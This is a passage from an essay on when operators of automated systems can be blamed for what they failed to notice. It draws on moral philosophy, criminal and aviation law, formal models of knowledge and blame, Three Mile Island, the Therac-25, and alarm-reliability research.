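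The claim that the operator *should* have known can mean that the operator breached a duty of inquiry or a norm of awareness. A duty of inquiry requires an action, such as opening the second screen after every release. A norm of awareness, which is what Sher and Rudy-Hiller rely on, requires a state of mind, such as realising that the relief valve might be stuck. A judge can often use a log to check whether the operator met a duty of inquiry. A norm of awareness is harder to apply, and critics doubt that it can support blame at all, because people do not choose what they notice. Sher drops the requirement of control and asks only that the lapse come from features of the person's own psychology, in Alessandra's case her concern for her children and her anxiety about conflict. His critics reply that tracing a lapse to a cause in someone's mind is not enough to justify blaming them. Rudy-Hiller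 keeps the requirement but argues that people have enough control over what they notice and remember to meet it. He holds people directly to blame for ignorance if they were capable of gaining the awareness and nothing significant got in the way.

It is also hard to show that the operator *could* have known. Sher says that a person was able to remember something if they would have remembered it in a suitable range of similar situations, but critics ask which situations belong in the range. Randolph Clarke and Rudy-Hiller look at the person's past performance instead. If the operator had opened the second screen after 46 of the last 50 releases, that would be good evidence that they were able to remember it, but not proof, because the ability may have declined since. A poor record doesn't prove that the operator was unable to remember, because they may have been able to but not cared enough.

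Fatigue, workload and training make this harder, because they change what the same operator can notice from one night to the next. Those 46 checks might all have taken place on quiet day shifts, while the accident happened at the end of a night shift with alarms sounding. If the judge compares the operator only with situations exactly like that night, what the operator could have noticed becomes nearly the same as what they did notice, and nobody is to blame for missing anything. If the judge includes quiet day shifts, the tired operator is blamed for lacking a rested operator's ability.

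A workable compromise is to ask how a competent, attentive operator would have done under the same conditions that the actual operator did not choose, such as the roster, the number of alarms and the quality of the training. This is the standard of attainable awareness, and experiments with comparable operators can help to apply it. It differs from the accounts of Sher and Rudy-Hiller in one respect, because they consider the individual's own abilities. On their account, an unusually gifted operator might be to blame for missing something that no one else could have caught, but that operator would still meet the standard for competent operators. A court or employer has good reason to prefer the common standard because operators can know it in advance, but it can be unfair to someone who was doing their best and should never have been given the job.

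The judge can, however, blame an operator who chose to do something that left them fatigued, such as staying up all night for fun before work, provided the operator could have foreseen the possible consequences.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Philosophers call this tracing. Almost everyone accepts it for drunk drivers, who may be unable to avoid hitting a pedestrian but could have avoided getting drunk. In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Timpe discusses Manuel Vargas's objection that the result must have been reasonably foreseeable at the time of the earlier choice, and that in many cases where people want to trace blame, it was not.

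One of his examples is Jeff, a middle manager who dismisses long-serving employees in a rude and degrading way. By the time of the dismissals Jeff's character is set, and he acts from habit without seeing that he is being rude. He freely chose to become that way at 15, because he had noticed that rude boys were popular with girls, but he could not have foreseen then that he would one day humiliate people he was laying off.

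John Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that Vargas describes the result too narrowly. The young Jeff could not have foreseen dismissing those employees on that day, but he could have foreseen treating some people badly as a result of becoming a jerk, and they think that is enough.

The same reasoning applies to an operator who, three years ago, skipped a training session on the second screen. The operator could not have foreseen this leak, but could have foreseen missing some fault that the session would have taught them to recognise. However, foreseeability described this broadly hardly limits how far back a judge can look, since anyone who neglects any part of their training can foresee that the neglect might matter some day.

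In another of Vargas's cases, Paulina freezes in terror when an alligator approaches her small son in a Florida park, and the child is killed. She had long known that she was afraid of large reptiles and could have had therapy, but she had no children then and no reason to think the fear would matter. Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that the case needs tracing. But if she is to blame, they say, the judge can trace her blame to her failure to read about Florida's wildlife before the trip. That is plausible for a parent visiting alligator country, but it would be much less plausible to blame an operator for not having studied a rare fault that no course or manual mentioned.

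Timpe limits tracing by making the likelihood needed for blame depend on the stakes. He compares two jugglers in a railway station who are equally likely to drop something, one using borrowed watches and the other glass vials of mustard gas. The second should think harder about that risk. So a small chance of missing a fault might be enough to blame an operator for skipping a training session on preventing explosions, but not one on saving fuel. Timpe admits that this is vague, though a judge can at least argue about likelihood and severity separately.

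A person can meet Timpe's full condition in three ways. They may have had a reasonable belief about the moral status of the act when they did it, or been culpably ignorant of it. They may have freely done something earlier that led to the act, while reasonably believing, or being culpably ignorant, that it might. Or they may have been blamelessly ignorant but would have done the same thing anyway. Timpe takes this last possibility from Thomas Aquinas and gives the example of an archer who shoots at a rustle in a bush, thinking it is a deer, and kills an enemy he had been planning to murder. In the valve case, it would cover an operator who would have left the backup valve open even after seeing the high reading. A judge should hesitate to conclude this without evidence, such as earlier high readings that the operator saw and ignored.

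The condition does not define "culpably ignorant". Timpe recognises that the account is circular if a person is culpably ignorant only when the judge can trace the ignorance to an earlier fault. He suggests, without defending it in detail, that a person might count as culpably ignorant only if most people in similar circumstances would have known. That would avoid the circularity but bring back the comparison with other people, so tracing would still apply the standard of attainable awareness, only at an earlier date.

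### Answering for harm without fault

All the accounts so far can leave nobody to blame, and automation makes that more likely. Meaningful human control, an influential framework, requires among other things that somebody in the chain of design or operation understands what the system can do and is in a position to take responsibility for it. An obvious objection is that real operators often lack the awareness such models assume. Longo (2026) points out in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* that when rescue teams supervise drone swarms, the system has already filtered, scored and ranked whatever the operator sees. Operators can keep formal responsibility after they have lost any practical chance to intervene, and blame then tends to fall on whoever was nearest, a position Longo calls the "moral crumple zone".

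This is a good reason not to assume that operators were aware of something just because their job was to supervise it. It also supports the standard of attainable awareness, which starts from what the system showed them. But excusing the operator does not identify anyone else who should explain the harm.

Baum and colleagues propose an answer for people who direct AI agents by setting the agents' goals and limits in advance. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. It might send an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, or decline so many meetings that a student loses contact with their supervisor. The leader could not have foreseen each of these actions, because they used the agent so that they wouldn't have to follow them. If responsibility required foreseeing each action, nobody would be responsible for actions like these.

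They say the leader is still answerable for the harm, which means the people affected can demand an explanation from her. She might justify what happened by showing that the instructions were sound and the agent's choices reasonable, or she might offer an excuse, such as a gap in the instructions that she could not have been expected to notice. If she can do neither, she may be to blame. The duty to answer is strict, meaning it does not depend on intention, recklessness or negligence.

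David Shoemaker objects that people can be answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody has that opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the proposal, replies that taking precautions is also a way of responding to reasons. The leader may have had no chance to stop that particular message, but she had a chance to take precautions against messages of that type.

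Whether this covers our valve operator depends on how much they could set up beforehand. An operator who was free to set an alarm on the outlet temperature had an opportunity of Kiener's second kind and should explain why there was no alarm. If the manufacturer had fixed every setting, the explanation should come mainly from the manufacturer. Baum and colleagues allow both parties to be fully answerable for the same harm, because one party's duty to explain does not reduce the other's.

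This approach lets an inquiry require an explanation before deciding whether anyone was at fault. But being called to account for an accident can feel much like being blamed, especially for a junior employee whose employer is also present. Baum and colleagues also leave open who should pay compensation.

### How the law divides the question

Legal systems have not settled on one standard. They use different ones for different people and different penalties.

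The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state criminal laws, defines knowledge, recklessness and negligence separately. A court would apply the definitions to a specific offence, but the valve case shows how they differ.

| Mental state | What the code requires | The operator who never opened the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Awareness of the relevant facts, and that the harm is practically certain to result | No, because the operator believed the relief valve was shut |
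| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | No, unless the operator suspected a leak |
| Negligence | A risk of that kind which the person should have been aware of, where missing it was a gross departure from reasonable care | Possibly |

Knowledge and recklessness require actual awareness, while negligence requires only attainable awareness. If a statute doesn't name a mental state for an offence, the code requires at least recklessness. Punishing people for risks they never noticed is therefore an exception that legislators have to specify.

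The code also has a rule for people who avoid finding out. Someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not. The rule could apply to an operator who felt fairly sure that the valve was leaking and avoided checking the thermometer so as not to confirm it, but it would not apply to our operator, who trusted the lamp.

For negligence, the code compares the person with a reasonable person "in the actor's situation", which raises the same problem of deciding which facts about the actor to hold fixed. According to the drafters' commentary, blindness or a sudden heart attack would count as part of the situation, but intelligence and temperament would not. Fatigue from a badly planned roster seems closer to blindness or a heart attack, though the wording leaves this open. Civil courts usually require only an ordinary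 lack of care, so an operator could be negligent in a claim for damages without being criminally negligent.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, has two tests for superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes by people under their control. Military commanders are liable if they knew of the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known". Other superiors are liable if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A commander who leaves a report of atrocities unopened on a desk might be liable for not having read it. A civilian official who does the same, with no idea what is in the report, has a much better defence, because it is hard to consciously disregard information without having seen it. The usual explanation is that commanders have tighter control over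 their forces and a stronger duty to keep themselves informed.

Regulation 376/2014, the European Union's law on reporting safety incidents in civil aviation, defines a "just culture" as one that does not punish front-line operators for actions or omissions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The first part of this definition resembles the attainable-awareness standard, since it measures operators against what their experience and training prepared them to do.

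Our operator falls between the two parts. They had learned what the thermometer meant, so never looking at it may not have been commensurate with their training, but one missed screen is hardly gross negligence. The regulation's more detailed rules favour the operator. An employer may not penalise staff on the basis of an incident report unless there was wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk. This rule is meant to encourage reporting, since people are less likely to report mistakes if a report can cost them their job. National criminal law still applies, so a pilot whom the employer may not penalise could still be prosecuted.

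These laws suggest that a judge should choose the standard based on the consequences of the verdict. A prison sentence nearly always requires that the operator was aware of the risk. Attainable awareness is enough for damages, retraining or a finding that the operator made an error, though a reporting system may have to forgive some errors that a civil court would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ends its survey with a similar possibility, that different kinds of responsibility have different epistemic conditions. Under either standard, evidence that the operator should have known about the risk cannot support a finding that the operator did know.

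### Measuring the degree of blame

The standards so far give a yes or a no. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. They compare how likely the harm was under the action that the person took with how likely it would have been under each alternative. For a harm φ, an action *a* and an alternative *a′*, the basic quantity is

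δ = max(0, Pr(φ if *a*) − Pr(φ if *a′*))

If the alternative would have made the harm more likely, δ is 0. When there are several alternatives, the highest result counts.

They then reduce the result if the better action would have been costly. Their example is Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Doing nothing raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame Bob. If *c* is the cost of an action and *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available action, they multiply δ by

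(*N* − max(0, *c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*))) / *N*

With *N* = 10 and an alternative that costs 4 more, the multiplier is 0.6. The judge has to choose *N*, and a larger *N* reduces the effect of costs.

Suppose that relief valves of this type stick after 1% of releases, and that a high thermometer reading raises the chance of a stuck valve to 90%. Leaving the backup valve open causes damage if the relief valve is stuck, and closing it causes damage if the relief valve is working. Ignoring how severe the damage is in each case, leaving the backup valve open is the better choice when the relief valve is more likely to be working than stuck.

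| Information used | Chance that the valve is stuck | Chance of damage if left open | Chance of damage if closed | Blameworthiness for leaving it open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |
| High thermometer reading | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Based on the lamp alone, closing the backup valve looks far worse than leaving it open, so the operator's blameworthiness is 0. With the thermometer reading, the blameworthiness is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

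The valve operator who never opened the screen could get either number, depending on whose probabilities the judge uses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the degree relative to the person's own state of knowledge before acting, and assume that the person's beliefs are reasonable. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss the same choice for a related measure. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. They note that a court may care less about what the doctor knew than about what he should have known, and they allow the calculation to use either. The valve operator gets 0 under actual awareness and 0.80 under attainable awareness, but the 0.80 applies only if a competent operator would have opened the screen. The formula cannot determine whether one would have,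 so a judge who starts from 0.90 has already assumed it.

The result also depends on which alternatives the judge includes. The table compares only two actions, but the operator could have read the thermometer first and then acted on the reading. Suppose the thermometer always reads high when the valve leaks. If a high reading raises the chance of a leak from 1% to 90%, then false high readings occur in only about one in 890 releases with a working valve. Reading the thermometer first would then cut the chance of damage from 0.01 to about 0.001. Even with the operator's own probabilities, the blameworthiness for leaving the backup valve open without checking the thermometer is therefore about 0.009, not 0.

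That number is tiny because a stuck valve was unlikely, and it would be the same if the leak could have killed a hundred people. With costs ignored, the formula doesn't account for how severe the harm is, though the case of Timpe's jugglers suggests that severity should matter. A judge would have to consider severity separately, perhaps by asking whether a minute's work is too much to avoid a 0.9% chance of that harm.

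Despite these gaps, the calculation is useful because it requires the judge to state the probabilities and the alternatives, where other people can challenge them. It also uses only what was known or knowable before the operator acted, so the fact that damage occurred does not raise the result. But 0.80 does not mean that the operator bears 80% of the blame, or that there is an 80% chance the operator was at fault. It does not measure causation either. Chockler and Halpern show this for their own measure with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. Only that marksman's shot causes the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

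## Testing what the interface made it possible to know

A judge can ask what anyone could have learned from the equipment before asking what an operator noticed. This requires a description of the plant, its displays and the operator training, but no evidence about who was on shift. The answer can settle part of the case early. If the displays looked the same whether or not the relief valve had shut, watching them more closely would not have revealed the leak.

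### Why ordinary logic credits operators with too much

In the logic behind the formal accounts of blame, people know everything that follows from their information, however long the derivation. Logicians call this logical omniscience. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* cites Konolige's observation that a chess player with unlimited powers of reasoning would know the result of the game after the first move. Likewise, a logically omniscient operator would know about the leak as soon as the thermometer read high, even if deducing it took three pages of thermodynamics.

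Yoram Moses and Marcia Shamo, who wrote the paper, wanted a model that allowed for limited reasoning and false conclusions, such as those an operator draws from a misleading lamp.

### Three tiers of knowledge

Moses and Shamo build up the operator's knowledge in three tiers. In the valve case they might look like this:

1. Explicit knowledge is what the displays present. The lamp is lit, and the outlet pipe is at 120°C.
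2. Automatic knowledge adds conclusions that take almost no effort, such as that 120 is above the limit of 60 printed beside the reading.
3. Bounded knowledge comes from applying the rules in the operator's mental model, which is their understanding of how the system works. One rule might be that a pipe above its limit after the command to shut means a leaking relief valve.

The operator applies each rule once, to facts from the first two tiers, and cannot use one rule's conclusion as the starting point for another. Moses and Shamo chose this limit because operators usually have to decide quickly. They make no claim about how people reason.

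The limit affects which training is good enough. Suppose one lesson taught operators that a hot pipe means a leaking relief valve, and another taught them to close the backup valve when the relief valve leaks. In the model, an operator who sees the hot pipe knows about the leak but doesn't know to close the backup valve, because that would take a second step. A procedure for closing the backup valve whenever the pipe exceeds a set temperature would remove the need for that step. Real operators can often manage two steps, so a judge shouldn't apply the limit literally. But the more steps a conclusion needs, the harder it is to argue that a competent operator would have reached it under pressure.

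The result also depends on whose rules go into the third tier. The model approximates attainable awareness if it uses the rules that every operator learned in training, and comes closer to actual awareness if it uses the rules that this operator believed, including any false ones. A judge who is testing the interface should use the rules from training.

### Soundness and adequacy

Displays and rules together are sound if everything the operator concludes from them is true, in every state the system can reach. They are adequate if they are sound and the operator also recognises every unacceptable state as unacceptable. Write Cφ for "the operator concludes that φ" and *bad* for "the system is behaving unacceptably":

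- Soundness: in every state, if Cφ then φ.
- Adequacy: soundness holds and, in every state, if *bad* then C(*bad*).

Adequacy has to include soundness, because otherwise an operator who believed at all times that something was wrong would pass.

Soundness fails when a broken warning light for brake fluid makes a driver falsely conclude that there is enough fluid. To illustrate a failure of adequacy, Moses and Shamo imagine an aircraft designer who decides that wheels are either up or down and saves money by fitting a single "wheels up" light. The light is never wrong, but it is off both when the wheels are locked down and when they are still moving, and landing is safe only in the first case.

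Moses and Shamo also prove that in a sound system, an operator with bounded reasoning never knows anything that a logically omniscient one would not. If the system is sound and the operator concludes φ from a certain display, then φ is true whenever the display looks like that. So φ is true in every state the operator cannot tell apart from the real one, which is the ordinary definition of knowing φ. Therefore, if a perfect reasoner could not know φ from the display, no set of true rules would let a human operator know it either.

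Assuming logical omniscience is therefore harmless when the test shows that a design is inadequate. A judge only has to find two states, one acceptable and one not, that look the same to the operator. This requires no evidence about anyone's memory, attention or intelligence. Showing that a perfect reasoner could have known the state proves much less, because the reasoning might be beyond any real operator.

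### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator finished entering the treatment data, then went back and changed it so quickly that the machine never registered the change. The screen showed the new values while the machine treated the patient according to the old ones.

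Moses and Shamo reduce what the operator could see to two items: whether she has entered no data, complete data or changed data, and whether the machine is not ready, ready or treating. In the unacceptable state, the machine is treating a patient without having processed the changed data.

They then compare two sequences that both end with changed data on the screen and the machine delivering treatment. In one, the machine has processed the change, and in the other, only the original data. The operator sees the same thing in both, so the design cannot be adequate.

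Soundness also fails, because the operator took the "ready" message to mean that the machine was ready to give the treatment shown on the screen, when it was not. Training could have fixed this, since an operator who had learned not to rely on the message would not have drawn a false conclusion from it. But she still could not have told a correct treatment from a wrong one without a change to the machine.

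Moses and Shamo propose blocking further action as soon as the operator edits the data, and turning the ready indicator red until the machine has processed the edit. They prove that the modified system is sound and adequate. They acknowledge that this is a modest test of the method, because investigators had already found the faults in the Therac-25.

Their definition of adequacy is also too weak for some questions of blame. It requires the operator to recognise an unacceptable state only once it exists, and in this model the machine is already treating the patient by then. The redesign avoids the problem because the operator can see, before she starts the treatment, that the machine is not ready. A judge who uses the test elsewhere should choose an unacceptable state that begins early enough for the operator to act on it.

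### The relief valve with and without the thermometer

In the valve case, that state is "the relief valve is still open after the command to shut", and the operator has until 10:06 to act. The table shows the results for different displays and different ways of reading them.

| Displays | How the operator reads them | Sound? | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp only | Lit means the valve has shut | No | No |
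| Lamp only | Lit means the system sent the command | Yes | No |
| Lamp and thermometer | Lit means the system sent the command; no rule about the temperature | Yes | No |
| Lamp and thermometer | Lit means the system sent the command; high means a leak | Yes | Yes |
| Lamp and thermometer | Lit means the valve has shut; high means a leak | No | No |

With the lamp alone, better training can stop the operator from being deceived but cannot help them detect the leak. With the thermometer added, the operator can detect the leak, but only if they know what a high reading means.

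The last row describes an operator who has learned the right rule about the thermometer and the wrong one about the lamp. When the valve sticks, this operator concludes both that it has shut and that it is leaking. The model allows such contradictions, but a real person would probably resolve this one by distrusting one instrument, possibly the wrong one.

The thermometer passes the test only because, in this example, it reads high when the valve leaks and at no other time. A single false high reading would make the rule unsound, so hardly any real instrument would pass. Moses and Shamo leave equipment malfunctions out of their Therac-25 model. A judge can likewise leave out rare thermometer faults, but not every malfunction, because the stuck relief valve is itself a malfunction.

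The judge must also decide which displays to include. The second screen was not open at 10:01, but the operator could have opened it. It makes sense to include every screen that an operator could have opened in time when testing the interface, and to ask separately whether a competent operator would have opened it.

### Predicting what the machine will do next

An operator can know that everything is in order now and still be wrong about what the machine will do next. This often happens with modes, which are settings that make the same machine behave in different ways. A presentation on Degani and Heymann's work, *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, quotes a pilot whose autopilot dropped out of altitude capture, the mode that levels an aircraft off at a chosen height. The aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute, too slowly for either pilot to notice, and there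 was no altitude warning. They found out when air traffic control asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet, and the pilot immediately began a descent to 24,000.

Degani and Heymann check for such surprises with four descriptions: how the machine behaves, what the task requires, what the user believes about the machine, and what the interface shows. They look for any point where the display and the manual would lead the user to expect one mode while the machine enters another. *Pilot autopilot interaction* applies a similar comparison to an autopilot's vertical modes and to an incident involving those modes.

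Suppose the control panel in the valve case has a reset button. In one mode, the button resends the command to shut the relief valve, while in another it reopens the valve, and the panel looks the same in both. The adequacy test finds no fault before the operator presses the button, because nothing is wrong yet. But the operator cannot predict what the button will do. The manufacturer can correct a manual that wrongly describes a mode shown on the panel, but the operator can't learn from any manual which mode the machine is in if the panel doesn't show it.

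Other tests deal with quantities that change continuously, such as speed or pressure. In control theory, a system is observable if someone can work out its internal state by watching its outputs over time. Suppose the plant in the valve case has a gauge that shows 900 litres of coolant at 10:01 and 880 at 10:03. Neither reading reveals a leak by itself, but together they give its rate:

(900 − 880) / 2 = 10 litres a minute

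The operator can also predict that, if the leak continues at that rate, 710 litres will be left at 10:20. Meeko Oishi, an engineer at the University of New Mexico, and her colleagues have developed tests of what a user can observe and predict. The tests impose stricter conditions on a person than on a computer doing the same job. In *Assessing information availability for user-interfaces of shared control systems under reference tracking*, Oishi (2014) examines what users can observe and predict in systems where the user sets a target and the automation decides how to reach it, sometimes after modifying the target. The user of such a system needs to know both the instruction and what the automation is doing with it.

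All these methods establish something about a model, so a judge has to check that the model fits the real system. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu describe formal verification as a way to prove mathematically that an "appropriately scaled" model has or lacks some property. A wider model can include more of what went wrong. For example, in *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model* (2010), Bolton and Bass model the person's mission and task behaviour as well as the device, its interface and its surroundings.

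### Three Mile Island

The relief-valve example is a simplified version of the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Just after 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened, as it was designed to do. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident but stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. More than a third of the coolant escaped through the valve and another drain line in the first 100 minutes, and the reactor core was badly damaged.

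The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the relief valve had also stuck open about a year before the accident, and that the plant had added an indicator light in response. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

The drain pipe below the valve also had a temperature sensor. One emergency procedure described 200°F (93°C) as a sign that the valve was open. Another required operators to close the backup valve (the block valve) when the pipe reached 130°F (54°C). The second procedure linked a reading directly to an action, so applying it took only one step of reasoning. During the accident the pipe reached 285°F (141°C).

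The operators had two explanations for the heat. The first was that the pipe always ran hot, because the relief valve or another valve leaked slightly. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered earlier readings just over 200°F. The President's Commission found that the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks and that nobody had closed the block valve, although the procedure required it. The second explanation was that the relief valve had just opened, as it was supposed to, and Zewe expected the pipe to take some time to cool. The commission found that operators had not received adequate information about how hot the pipe would be after the valve opened.

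The 130°F rule had become useless for detecting a stuck valve, because the pipe had been above that temperature for weeks. Heat left over from a normal valve opening could also hide a leak for a while. Neither fully explained the 285°F reading, which was far hotter than those Zewe remembered, and a pipe with no steam flowing through it should have been cooling. But to use those clues, an operator had to know how hot the pipe became with a slight leak and how fast it cooled without one.

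The water-level gauge on the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system, also misled them, although it was working correctly. The level rose while the reactor was losing coolant, partly because steam forming in the reactor pushed water into the tank. The operators took the high level to mean that the system had plenty of water, and they had been trained not to let the tank fill completely. They therefore cut the emergency water supply from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Without that cut, the core would have survived even with the relief valve stuck open.

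George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and found a high water level with low pressure, a combination he had never seen. In his experience, a high level had always meant plenty of water. That rule was still unsound, because it was false in a state the plant could reach. The earlier calculation with the coolant gauge would also have failed here, because it assumes that the gauge measures all the coolant, and this one measured only the level in one tank.

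An expert could still have deduced the leak from other signs. Pressure in the cooling system was low, and at 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building. Temperature and pressure in that building were also rising. The available information was therefore probably enough to reveal the leak within the first half hour, unlike in the Therac-25 case. The operators mainly lacked rules for interpreting the signs together.

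The President's Commission found that the operators' training had put too little emphasis on a fundamental understanding of the reactor. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The company had not told its customers about these failures or emphasized in its training that a relief valve stuck open drains coolant from the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also commissioned a separate study of how far control room design, training and emergency procedures had caused the operators' errors.

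At 6:22 the operators closed the block valve, which stopped the leak. It is unclear why they closed it. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, testified that a supervisor from the next shift suggested it, but also that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to do. If the second account is right, they stopped the leak without knowing that a valve was leaking.

### Salience, time and competing tasks

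Moses and Shamo assume that every display is prominent and clear enough for its purpose. At Three Mile Island, 14 seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running. No water was getting through, because a valve was closed on each of the pipes they fed, but he did not notice the two lights that showed this. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Nobody discovered the closed valves for eight minutes. Under a model that lists both lights as explicit knowledge, he would count as having known about them from the start.

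A judge can correct for the covered light by leaving it out of the first tier, along with any other instrument that the operator could not see from where they had to work. Some of the important indicators at Three Mile Island were on the back of the control panel. The second light is harder, because it was visible and the operator still missed it. To find out how easy it was to miss, someone would have to test comparable operators.

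The model also leaves out the time it takes to reason. It assumes the operator knows every conclusion as soon as the display changes, which in the valve case is 10:01 if the second screen is open. If a competent operator needs two minutes to finish the checks that follow a release, one to find the right screen and one to rule out a faulty sensor, they will know about the leak at 10:05. That leaves a minute to close the backup valve, which a single telephone call could use up.

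Competing tasks cause a similar problem, because the operator in the model can apply every rule at once and without effort. Moses and Shamo leave open how many separate conclusions a person can reach in one round of reasoning. The crew at Three Mile Island had to deal with more than 100 alarms within minutes, a rising water level to control and, an hour later, violently shaking coolant pumps.

Moses and Shamo advise designers against trying to make a system adequate by adding a display for every fact an operator might need. Each new display would make the others harder to notice, and the model does not account for that.

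## Judging whether an alert gave the operator knowledge

A log showing that an alarm sounded at 10:01 does not prove that the operator knew about the fault from then on, although people often draw that conclusion after an accident and hold it against the operator. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, a stall warning sounded repeatedly while the pilots kept the aircraft in a stall. How much an operator can learn from an alarm depends partly on how often it is false and on whether the operator has time to check it.

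### The share of alarms that are true

When there is a fault, an alarm can sound (a hit) or stay silent (a miss). When there is no fault, it can sound (a false alarm) or correctly stay silent. The hit rate is the share of faults that set off the alarm. An operator who hears the alarm needs to know the share of alarms that are true, which can be very different from the hit rate.

Suppose the plant in the relief-valve case has an alarm for a stuck valve. The valve is stuck in 1 of every 1,000 hours. The alarm sounds in 99% of the hours with a fault and in 2% of the hours without one. Over 100,000 hours, that gives:

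| | Alarm sounds | Alarm silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve stuck | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Valve working | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,097 | 97,903 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms are true, which is about 4.7%, or one in 21. Bayes' theorem gives the same result directly:

Pr(stuck if alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.047

The share is low mainly because faults are rare. *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler's 2024 doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan, gives the example of a much worse detector, which catches 80% of signals and gives a false alarm on 40% of occasions without a signal. Yet 57% of its alarms are true, because signals are present 40% of the time.

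An operator who hears the valve alarm is therefore not justified in believing that the valve is stuck. The alarm raises the chance from 0.1% to only 4.7%, so closing the backup valve at once would be a mistake about 95% of the time. That chance is also far short of the "high probability" that the Model Penal Code treats as knowledge. In the logic of indistinguishable states, the operator does not know that the valve is stuck even when the alarm is true, because a false alarm would have sounded the same.

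The operator is entitled to believe that the thermometer is worth checking. If it always reads high when the valve leaks, and reads high one time in a hundred when it doesn't, then an alarm together with a high reading means a leak about 83% of the time (99 true cases against 20 false ones). That justifies closing the backup valve if the two possible kinds of damage are about equally bad.

Each check takes a minute, so finding one leak takes about 21 minutes of checking, spread over some six weeks of running. More generally, a check that would prevent the harm is worth making if the harm outweighs the burden of a single check by more than about 21 to 1. An operator with nothing else to do would struggle to justify skipping the check, but one who had to leave a more urgent job to make it would have a better excuse.

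A judge should not assume that the operator knew the 4.7% figure. In an experiment Schuler describes, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems and asked how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the disease. The physicians got 10% of the answers right when the information came as probabilities and 46% when it came as counts of people. An operator reading a technical manual during a shift is unlikely to do better.

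Operators learn mostly from experience, which can mislead them too. There is a 38% chance that 20 of these valve alarms in a row will all be false. An operator who has seen only false alarms might reasonably suspect that the alarm is useless, and if nobody at the plant corrected this impression, the plant's managers share the blame for it.

### Compliance and reliance

Operators can depend on an alarm in two ways, which Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is not acting while it is silent. In principle, compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance on how often silence means that nothing is wrong.

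The valve alarm's silence is correct in 97,902 of 97,903 hours, so relying on it is almost always safe. An operator who missed the one leak that set off no alarm has a good excuse, unless there were other signs of trouble. An operator who ignored the alarm in one of the 99 hours when it was true cannot use the same excuse. The alarm is usually wrong, which may explain why the operator didn't close the backup valve, but not why they didn't look at the thermometer.

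Designers can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing the threshold at which the alarm sounds. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. Experimenters have tested how each kind of error affects people doing another task at the same time, and Schuler summarises many of the results.

Dixon and Wickens (2006) had participants fly ten simulated missions while monitoring gauges for system failures, of which there were ten. One group had no automated aid and another had a perfect one. The other two had aids that were 67% reliable, one with five false alarms added and the other with five misses added. False alarms made people worse at dealing with the failures, while misses made them worse at their other tasks, presumably because they no longer trusted the aid to alert them and kept looking at the gauges. This fits Meyer's distinction well.

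Later results were less consistent. Dixon and colleagues (2007) compared 60% reliable aids that produced either only misses or only false alarms. Misses reduced reliance, as expected, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. People with the false-alarm-prone aid also did worse at a tracking task than people with no aid. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found nearly the opposite. Student pilots who did a tracking task while watching for conflicts with other aircraft performed better when the aid gave four false alarms for every miss than when it made equal numbers of each.

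A judge cannot assume that a history of false alarms made an operator careless about everything. The effect depends on the task, how bad a miss would be, and how easily the operator can dismiss a false alarm. Misses seem to damage trust more quickly than false alarms do. In a simulated chemical plant, Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that blind compliance fell by about 25% when the share of true alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. Blind reliance fell by the same amount when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%.

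### When people check and when they ignore

Four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), also in a simulated chemical plant, are the most useful for judging blame because they varied whether participants could check an alarm. The share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%.

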